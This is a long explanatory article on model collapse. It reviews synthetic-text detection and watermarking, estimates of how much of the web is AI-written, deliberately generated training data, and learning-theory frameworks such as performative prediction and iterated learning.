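A watermark is a hidden pattern built into a text so that its origin can be detected. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary the model slightly favours at each step. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 130 is very unlikely to occur by chance. The pattern doesn't depend on style, so the test should rarely flag unusual human writing as synthetic.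 But it can only identify text from models that use the watermark, and heavy rewriting can erase the pattern.

Detectors instead use statistical signs of machine writing, such as unusually predictable wording, so they don't need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested a detector in a training loop where the data didn't show which texts were human. They adjusted the training data with importance sampling, which draws some texts more often than others. This prevented collapse in two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved performance when there was enough human text.

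Screening a large collection is harder, because even a detector with a low error rate can remove a lot of human writing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human ones. It removes 90 synthetic documents and 45 human ones. The synthetic share falls from 10% to about 1%, but a third of the discarded documents are human-written.

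The effect on the tail depends on which human documents the detector removes. If all 45 belonged to one small genre, the filter could eliminate that genre while its average error rate stayed at 5%. This could happen because some human writing, such as legal contracts and medical notes, is repetitive and predictable, as synthetic text often is.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a detector for training data. The detector combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much several language models disagree about how predictable a text is. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents and none of the news. Removing the flagged documents would therefore have raised the amount of news relative to legal contracts by about 27%. Setting the threshold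 on a separate sample of clean documents brought the error rate to between 4% and 7% for every type of text.

The better threshold required more than 100 clean documents of each type. Developers can find that many for a common genre in text from before the spread of language models, but there may be too few for a rare dialect or a new subject, so the types of text most at risk are also the hardest to protect. The test used computer-generated templates for everything except source code, so error rates on real documents could be quite different.

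The same detector scored a random synthetic document higher than a random clean one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on which model had written the synthetic text. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters. These results are weak evidence of how well the detector would recognize text from much larger models, which write more convincingly.

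Filtering too much can also remove the information that a developer wants to protect. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% synthetic, then removed the most suspicious parts and trained a model on the rest. Removing up to 60% of the collection did not change how many facts the model learned. At 75%, almost all the synthetic text was gone and the filter had started to delete the facts. Recall fell from 100% to 75% with one kind of synthetic text and from 88% to 63% with another. The researchers knew how much of the collection was synthetic because they had built it, but a developer using data from the web would have to guess when to stop.

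## Is model collapse happening to the models people use?

There is no clear public evidence that model collapse is happening to the models people use, though few public measurements could reveal it at an early stage. These models train on a lot of synthetic text. Estimates of how much of the writing on English web pages is machine-generated range from a tenth to a third, and developers also add large amounts of synthetic text to training data on purpose. New models still keep outscoring old ones on standard tests. Chatbots do write more uniformly than people, but preference training can cause this even in a model that was not trained on earlier models' output.

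### How much of the web is machine-written?

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

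The higher figure comes from pages with a publication date. These make up only 10% to 15% of the sample and are not a random selection, according to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the study. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it flagged 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones, the total would be 10% only if newer pages made up about a quarter of the web. If their share is larger, pages with dates must be more likely than other pages to contain AI text.

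Other studies count only new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, a commercial version of Pangram classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew considers its own 35% broadly in line with this, but the match is partly a coincidence because Pew's figure covers all pages dated since late 2022, including those from 2023, when AI text was still uncommon.

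The highest count comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reported that 74.2% of new English pages contained some AI text in April 2025. Only 2.5% were entirely AI-written, and 71.7% were mixed. Counting only pages that were more than 40% AI-written would lower the total to 28% or 39%, depending on whether Law's breakdown gives shares of the mixed pages or of all pages. Either figure is close to what Dolezal and colleagues found, so differing definitions of an AI-written page explain much of the apparent disagreement.

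Ahrefs also took one page from each domain, which gives a small business's website as much weight as a national newspaper's. It used its own detector, which it was about to release to customers, and Law gives no error rates for it.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports another count, which covers only articles. The marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 web addresses with a detector called Surfer. It found that AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two had stayed about equal since. Axios also cites a 2022 Europol report that included an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. None of these counts comes close to 90%, unless content with any trace of AI is counted as AI-generated.

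The largest academic estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. After trying to correct for detector errors, they estimate that about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by the end of that period.

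| Estimate | Pages counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Law | New English pages, one per domain, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |
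| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for errors | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages from the same crawl | The same | 32.8% |

### Why the same detector gives 10% and 33%

The estimates of 10% and 32.8% are hard to reconcile, because both studies used Open Pangram on English pages in Common Crawl, only a month apart. Correcting for errors explains little of the gap. Suppose a detector flags a share $f$ of pages. If it catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

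$$\theta = \frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

Open Pangram detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English writing in test texts that were not in its training data. With $f = 10\%$ and $e = 1\%$, Pew's figure becomes 13%, still far below 32.8%.

Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. For their estimate to be right, it would have had to flag roughly 27% of English-only pages in August 2026, while Pew's version flagged 10%. The 27% figure is approximate because their statistical model also lets the error rates change after 2021. Most of the gap must therefore come from how each team applied the detector.

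The two teams set the cut-off score differently. Pew chose one that brought its results close to those of Pangram's commercial model, while Visokay and colleagues chose one that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on benchmark texts. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other boilerplate and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew used the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. Any of these choices could change the result, and finding out which matters most would require running both methods on the same pages.

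False alarms are an even bigger problem on pages that mix English with another language. The detector flagged 28.5% of these pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20.2% of such pages now contain AI text, so well over half of the current flags on them are probably wrong. On pages without any English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests. Each flagged page therefore has to represent nearly three, and the estimate of 17% depends heavily on a single multilingual benchmark with text from 2023-era models.

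Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, to the English analysis because it works on a different principle from the first. It contributed little because it performed close to chance on real web pages. They report an interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the overall share, but the disagreement with Pew suggests the real uncertainty is much larger.

It is more certain that the share is rising than how large it is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Pew's uncorrected figures also keep rising. The overall share can rise even if the share among new articles is flat, as Graphite found, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones. But a flat share among new articles wouldn't easily explain why the increase got faster.

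AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central domains and 27.5% of pages from the least central ones. The least central domains include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the total increase in AI text since 2021. Much of the web's information about unusual or very local subjects probably comes from sites like these. If so, AI text is spreading fastest among the sources of rare knowledge, although pages written with a chatbot can still be accurate.

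We can't tell from these shares what any model trained on, because developers filter the web and give some sources more weight than others. If a developer trained on the whole web, with a constant human share of 76%, a mistake that every model repeats would settle at about a third of the amount that one model adds. That limit rises as the human share falls, so the trend in the human share matters more than its present level.

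### Synthetic text added on purpose

Developers also produce synthetic text for their own models. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that rephrased and augmented web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages use synthetic instructions, preferences and step-by-step reasoning. NVIDIA has built datasets of this kind for its Nemotron models, covering skills such as programming, scientific reasoning and web search.

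This differs from the early experiments, which trained each model on the previous model's output without guiding or checking it. In NVIDIA's software, the user can specify how topics or types of reader should vary, so that the generator doesn't produce only the ones it would produce most often. Programs and other language models then check the results and reject faulty records. How well this works depends on the quality of both the sampling and the checks.

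Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, provide the most systematic public test of how such text affects pretraining. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data. The natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Mistral-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

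- "High-quality" rephrasings rewrote web pages in clear, well-structured English, in the manner of Wikipedia.
- Question-and-answer rephrasings turned the information on a page into a conversation.
- Synthetic textbooks presented new material on topics chosen from web keywords, often with exercises.

In their main comparison, Kang and colleagues trained models on datasets with 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text and measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on natural text, but models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%.

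Textbooks were less useful, and models trained only on them did notably worse than those trained on web pages. Models trained on a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, while those trained on 67% textbooks stayed behind. For small models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

The two kinds of text probably give different results because their information comes from different sources. When a generator rephrases a page, it mainly changes the wording, so much of what a person wrote remains. A synthetic textbook starts from little more than a keyword, so its content, including any gaps and mistakes, comes mostly from the generator. Kang and colleagues say their textbook results match the patterns in the model-collapse literature, while their rephrasing results do not.

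They also fitted a scaling law for models of a fixed size,

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If a small share of synthetic data did permanent harm, as *Strong Model Collapse* predicts for some cases, mixtures should have a higher $E$ than natural text. When Kang and colleagues fitted a similar law that also included model size, they found the opposite, with a lower floor for every mixture than for web text alone.

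This is evidence against applying the pessimistic theory to all synthetic data, but the floor is an extrapolation far beyond the models Kang and colleagues trained. The same method predicts a lower floor for pure textbooks, even though those models did worse than the ones trained on web text at the sizes tested. The comparison with unfiltered web pages also gives synthetic data an advantage, because rephrasing cleans up messy pages. Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing to aggressive filtering, and careful selection of natural text might have produced some of the same gain.

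The study covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so errors could not build up over generations. Its vocabulary results give a small reason to worry about losing rare content. Synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of words than the web did, and loss was higher on words that were common in the tests but rare in a training set, such as some Danish and Turkish words.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also favours mixtures. Mixing in rephrased text raised scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points across four model sizes, about ten times the variation between repeated runs. The paper also found that original web text remained essential for commonsense reasoning and linguistic variety. A developer who looked only at the average gain could miss this.

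*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of synthetic text in a trillion-token dataset rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. The 25% share was the highest tested at that size, so the optimum could be higher. Kang and colleagues found instead that larger models tolerated high synthetic shares less well. The two studies generated their synthetic text in different ways, and neither trend can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

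Whether synthetic text appears to harm a model can also depend on the test. In a smaller experiment from *Continually self-improving AI*, perplexity kept improving as the amount of synthetic text grew, but accuracy on most question-answering tests peaked at 75 billion synthetic tokens and then declined. Neither measure tracks rare cases separately.

Rephrasing may lose some detail even when the result is accurate. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web document as a Wikipedia-style article. The rewritten versions average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the original collection. Some of the text removed is probably repetition or clutter, but the model can also easily drop an odd remark or unusual phrase. The training mixture keeps the original documents, so details missing from the rewrites are not lost completely.

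### What rising scores can and can't rule out

New models are still improving, which is evidence against a general decline caused by synthetic data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, scored 150.

Rising scores are strong evidence against collapse in the sense of models becoming useless, but much weaker evidence against collapse under milder definitions. Developers have also increased computing power and improved their training methods, so scores could rise even if synthetic data were holding them back somewhat. Measuring that effect would require an otherwise identical model trained without the synthetic data.

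An average benchmark score can hide losses on rare subjects, just as an average test loss can. Many benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Developers can remove bad synthetic examples most easily for these tasks, so collapse may appear there last.

### Two ways to lose variety

Several studies suggest that AI writing is more uniform than human writing in some respects. Dolezal and colleagues converted the text of each website into numbers that represent its meaning and compared the sites in pairs. Pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were on average 33% more similar than pairs of other sites. Websites overall were also more similar in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47.

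They found no significant loss of stylistic variety. The correlation between AI text and similarity of style was 0.24, but with only 33 months of data, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Both correlations also compare quantities that may change over time for other reasons. For instance, if more of the new sites were advertisements, their text might become more similar in meaning whether people or AI wrote it.

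Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can also depend on how it is measured. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI-written news articles were less similar on average to human ones, which can add variety to the news as a whole. But their similarity scores varied less, so the AI articles were also more tightly grouped, and measuring only that spread would show a loss of diversity.

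None of this shows that recursion caused the uniformity. Chatbots also go through preference training, such as RLHF, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people like. This can narrow even a model that learned language only from human text. In the idealized café, RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/10 gives the same mix of drinks as ten rounds of selection and retraining, so no amount of sampling from the final model could reveal which process narrowed it.

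In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training by comparing models that had learned from example answers with models that had then gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models with the additional training gave substantially less varied answers to the same prompt, but handled unfamiliar kinds of input better. Preference training can therefore reduce variety without a chain of models trained on earlier models' output.

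The table shows which studies can separate the two causes.

| Study | Varies preference training? | Varies recursive data? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes, over six generations |
| Roe and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but measures traits instead of variety |
| Kang and colleagues | No | One round only |
| Dolezal and colleagues | No | No |

Preference training is a better-supported explanation for the uniformity of current chatbots than recursive training, because experiments show that it reduces variety under realistic conditions and almost every chatbot goes through it. Guo and colleagues showed that recursive training can make a small model's output less varied even without preference training, but they discarded the human answers after the first generation and used restrictive sampling. The studies of deployed models and the web measure the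 combined result of everything developers do, so they can't separate the two causes.

The two processes can also reinforce each other. Developers and web users mostly generate text with models that have already had instruction or preference training. When that text enters a pretraining dataset, the next model can pick up the narrowing before its own preference training. OpenAI's goblins may have passed from one model to the next in a similar way, through fine-tuning data.

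### When people write like models

Fresh human data can correct a model's mistakes only if people don't make the same mistakes. Bestvater and colleagues found that several habits of AI writing have become more common on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Use of words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than doubled, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common.

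This doesn't show that people have changed how they write, because the pages include AI text. If 35% of the text came from AI and the human rate of em dashes hadn't changed, the AI text would need about 21 em dashes per 10,000 words to explain the rise. That is less than four times the human rate, which seems plausible. The vocabulary figures are also odd, because nearly all the increase came before mid-2024, while the share of AI pages kept growing afterward. The early 2023 samples included few pages dated after ChatGPT's release, so the starting point may be unreliable.

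Speech provides better evidence, since people have to say the words themselves. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues analysed about 280,000 videos of talks and presentations from academic YouTube channels. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", became noticeably more common after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts written with a chatbot's help, so the result doesn't prove that people had absorbed the vocabulary. Either way, developers who train on transcripts will have these words in their data.

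Writing with a model can also make different people's texts more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more similar with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The loss of variety came mostly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This again suggests that feedback training reduces variety, and it shows that a document with a human author can still be influenced by a model.

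A small change to an earlier formula shows what dependence would do. Suppose that a share $a$ of each training set is fresh human data, that each model adds a shift of $b$, and that people adopt a fraction $c$ of the total shift $s$. Then $s = a\,c\,s + (1-a)(s+b)$, so the shift settles at

$$s = \frac{1-a}{a(1-c)}\,b.$$

If people adopt a fifth of the shift, the limit is 25% higher than with independent human data, and if they adopt half, it is twice as high. Only complete imitation would remove the limit, and no evidence suggests that people are close to that.

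Human imitation of chatbots would also make AI text harder to count. Visokay and colleagues calibrated their detector on human writing from before 2022, and their main model allows the detector's error rates to change only once after that. If people gradually pick up chatbots' writing habits, the detector will misclassify more and more human pages as AI-written.

### How could one detect early collapse?

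Early collapse would probably appear first as a growing gap between a model's performance on common and rare material. A developer could check for this by sorting a private collection of human text by how rare its subjects and expressions are, then measuring each new model's loss separately on each part. It would do this before preference training, because that training also narrows a model's output and would affect the results.

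Comparing successive models isn't enough to detect collapse, because newer models are usually larger and may improve on everything. Their loss on rare text could fall but still be higher than it would have been without synthetic data. A developer could test for this by training two smaller models with the same method and the same amount of text, one on the current mixture and the other on documents known to be written by humans. If the first model did worse mainly on rare text, and the gap grew when the developer repeated the test with later crawls, this would be good evidence of collapse.

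Such a test should use the probabilities that the models assign to real text, not just samples of their output. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a researcher needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can check the phrase directly and detect a fall to 1 in a million. The test should also cover groups of people, because minorities disappeared from some of the image experiments.

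Outside researchers can run part of this test on models whose developers also release the version before preference training. Most commercial chatbots give access only to the finished model, often without full probabilities. Researchers can prompt these chatbots repeatedly to see whether a new one gives less varied answers than an old one, but they can't determine the cause this way.

The test collection has to be old enough, or well enough documented, to rule out AI influence. Text from before 2022 meets this condition but can't be used to test a model on a newly discovered disease or recent slang. For those subjects, someone has to record new material from people whose use of AI is known. The collection also has to stay out of the training data, because a model that has memorized a rare passage will predict it well even if it has lost almost everything else on the subject.

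## How does the loop compare with other processes that learn from their own effects?

Two older theories describe learners whose results become data for later learners. Performative prediction, from machine learning, explains how real data pull a series of models back towards the truth. Iterated learning, from cognitive science, explains where the series ends up without that pull. Neither fits model collapse exactly, because performative prediction assumes that a model changes the world it predicts, and the main theorem of iterated learning assumes that learners follow the rules of probability.

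### Predictions that change their target

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their framework, the data come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the model in use. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss on an example $Z$, they define two kinds of good model:

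$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about.

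The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it has a lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

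The difference between stable and optimal models is extreme when a language model trains only on its predecessor's output. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each distribution reproduces itself, so every model is stable. The cross-entropy of a model on its own output is its entropy, which is 0.71 for a café model with the correct proportions and zero for one that produces only coffee. The performatively optimal model is therefore completely collapsed. Retraining doesn't optimize for this outcome, however.

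### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance of 1 apart, the distributions they bring about are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move.
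- $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A large $\gamma$ means that the data clearly favour one set of parameters.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Otherwise, it may never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

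For estimating a mean with the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1 for convergence. When synthetic data replace all earlier data, shifting the model's mean by 1 shifts the mean of its output by 1, so $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1. Earlier sampling errors are then never corrected, and they accumulate as the model's mean drifts. If a share $a$ of each dataset is fresh and real, $\varepsilon$ falls to $1-a$, and each round removes a fraction $a$ of the earlier error. With unlimited samples, any positive share is enough for convergence.

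The theorem for finite samples is stricter and requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$, which in this example means more than half of the data must be real. The required number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the error in the mean example stays bounded with any positive share of fresh data.

A small share of real data is not always enough if the model exaggerates. Suppose a sampler at a temperature of 1.2 multiplies the variance of a bell curve by 1.2 in each round, while a share $a$ of the data is fresh. Then

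$$\sigma_{n+1}^2 = a\,\sigma_0^2 + 1.2\,(1-a)\,\sigma_n^2,$$

which converges only if more than a sixth of the data are real. With 25% real data, the variance settles at 2.5 times its true value. With 10%, it grows without limit.

Nor does convergence guarantee a good model. At a temperature of 0.9 and with no real data, the variance converges to zero.

The assumption about curvature is doubtful for large neural networks, as is Barzilai and Shamir's condition about information. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail without this curvature, no matter how low the sensitivity is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

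### Has the world changed, or only the sample?

When the bank raises its interest rates, more people default, so the new data are the right test of its model. In the café, customers still order hot chocolate 1% of the time, whatever the model produces. Only the sample of orders has deteriorated, so the right test is the loss on real orders, which neither definition of a good model includes.

A model can therefore do very well by performative standards and still be wrong about the original population. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its own data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes. The paper also discusses whether such predictors are valuable. The same question applies to a classifier that agrees almost perfectly with its predecessor's labels.

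The fit improves if people start to write like chatbots, because the human population that later models should match then really has changed.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model leads to the same data whenever it is deployed. If data accumulate, the next training set depends on every earlier model, so deploying the same model at generation 2 and at generation 50 would lead to different training sets. The theory therefore suits replacement, or a constant mixture of real and synthetic data, better than a growing archive.

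### When feedback amplifies a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a narrower feedback loop in which data accumulates. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels another $k$. All of these are added to the existing dataset, and a new model trains on the combined set. The inputs are always real, so only the labels can deteriorate.

Suppose a dataset has 900 pictures of female health workers, 600 nurses and 300 doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A classifier that maximizes accuracy labels every new picture "nurse". If 900 pictures labeled this way are added to the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and after another 900 it reaches 89%. A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions makes more mistakes on individual pictures but keeps the share near 67%.

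Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output stays within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. If $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total bias added by the loop never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

This agrees with the earlier limit of $(1-a)b/a$ for a repeated shift of $b$, where $a = m/(m+k)$ is the human share. The latest model adds another $b$, for a total of $b/a$.

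Their experiments show how much the size of $\delta$ matters. In an image dataset that was half dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though models labelled 80% of the new images. Accuracy improved at the same time because the dataset grew tenfold.

The result was much worse for pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of them as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the data was model-labelled and 95% when half was. For activities in which men were the majority, the labels became more male in the same way. Most of the increase for women came from the first model, before any feedback.

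In a text experiment, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 for 13 rounds, and the model wrote 80% of the new continuations. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likelier words, the average number of quotation marks in a passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory allowed. They attribute the excess to beam search having no calibration guarantee.

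Biases can also grow in a direction that looks like an improvement, as when models become less toxic than their data. A classifier flagged 23% of the original text as toxic but only 14.5% of the first model's output. Under beam search, the share fell to 11.5%.

Taori and Hashimoto stabilized beam search by training each model for five times as many epochs, so that it nearly memorized its data and reproduced its proportions. But perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, which shows that a method can keep one statistic stable while making the model much worse at predicting language.

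### Chains of learners

Iterated learning began as a way to study how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a version in which every learner starts with the same prior, $P(h)$, which gives a probability to each hypothesis $h$ about the language. The learner hears some data $d$, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, adopts a hypothesis, and produces data for the next learner. A learner needs little evidence to adopt a hypothesis with a high prior probability.

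If learners choose hypotheses at random according to their updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. To see why the prior is a resting point, suppose one generation's hypotheses already follow it. The next generation adopts $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) = P(h),$$

so nothing changes. From any other starting point, the original data influence the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. The amount of data affects the speed of convergence but not the result. The theorem does require that the chain can move between all the hypotheses.

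Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that share a single word but use it differently for half of the objects it might describe. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous speaker uses the word for it. In one of their settings, speakers make an error 5% of the time, and the prior probability of language 1 is 60%. The table shows the probability that a learner adopts language 1 when the first speaker uses language 2.

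| Generations after the first speaker | Learners who sample | Learners who choose the most probable language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| Limit | 60% | 95% |

Half of the objects give no information about the language. After seeing one of these, a learner who samples chooses language 1 in 60% of cases, but a learner who picks the most probable language always chooses language 1. The second learner's limit would still be 95% if the prior favoured language 1 by only 51% to 49%.

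*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) likewise finds that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a feature found in nearly every language need not reflect a strong bias in learners. By the same reasoning, uniform output from a late generation of models doesn't show that the first model had a strong bias toward it. Neural networks are probably closer to learners that choose the most probable hypothesis, since Griffiths and Kalish note that the networks' usual training method can be interpreted as a search for that hypothesis.

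The café's simple copying model falls outside the theorem because it can get stuck on one drink. If each learner instead adds one imaginary order of each drink before estimating the proportions, it is using a prior that treats all mixtures of the three drinks as equally likely. With 1,000 orders per generation, hot chocolate's expected share then rises from 1% to about 17% after 231 generations and eventually reaches a third. This final average depends only on the prior, not on what customers ordered.

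The prior can also be implicit in the training method. Zhang and Chen study regression with more weights than examples, where each model uses the smallest weights that fit the previous model's labels. These weights are zero in any direction the examples don't cover. With 100 weights, 50 examples per generation, independent inputs and no noise, each generation keeps on average half of the signal, measured by the squared size of the weights. After ten generations, about 0.1% is left. Zhang and Chen describe the late stage as convergence to a baseline that no longer contains the original signal.

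### Do language models converge to a prior?

*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) credits Ren and colleagues (2024) with showing that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in language models. Their argument assumes that a model learns from examples in its prompt approximately by Bayes' rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning to measure what a model expects before it sees any evidence. It warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that the process may degenerate into model collapse if researchers ignore this gap.

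Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran the most direct test, with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. Over ten generations, they fine-tuned each model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They restarted from the same pretrained model every time, so that each learner had the same prior. Among other things, they measured compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical structures.

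Compositionality rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. To check whether the rise came from removing irregularities in the original text, the researchers repeated the test with completely regular artificial text. The score began at 0.52, reached 0.54 at generation 3 and ended at 0.33. Only selecting the top 70% of passages by quality, rather than a random 70%, sustained compositionality.

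Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the ordinary account of model collapse predicts only a steady decline, whereas iterated learning predicts a rise followed by a fall. They reason that repeated learning first favours regular structure, which is easy to learn, and then destroys it unless the text also has to communicate something. But the theorem about convergence to the prior doesn't by itself predict this pattern. The rise from regular text was small, and statistical accounts of collapse don't require every measure of language to fall steadily. The quality filter used a larger model to judge the passages, so its success could come from the outside information that any good verifier provides. The researchers describe the link to iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence.

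*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes an example that looks like a model drifting toward its prior. After several rounds of training on synthetic text, the model's continuation of one person's biography gave different institutions and credentials and was more generically clinical. One passage isn't enough to tell whether this happens generally.

### Where the two frameworks disagree

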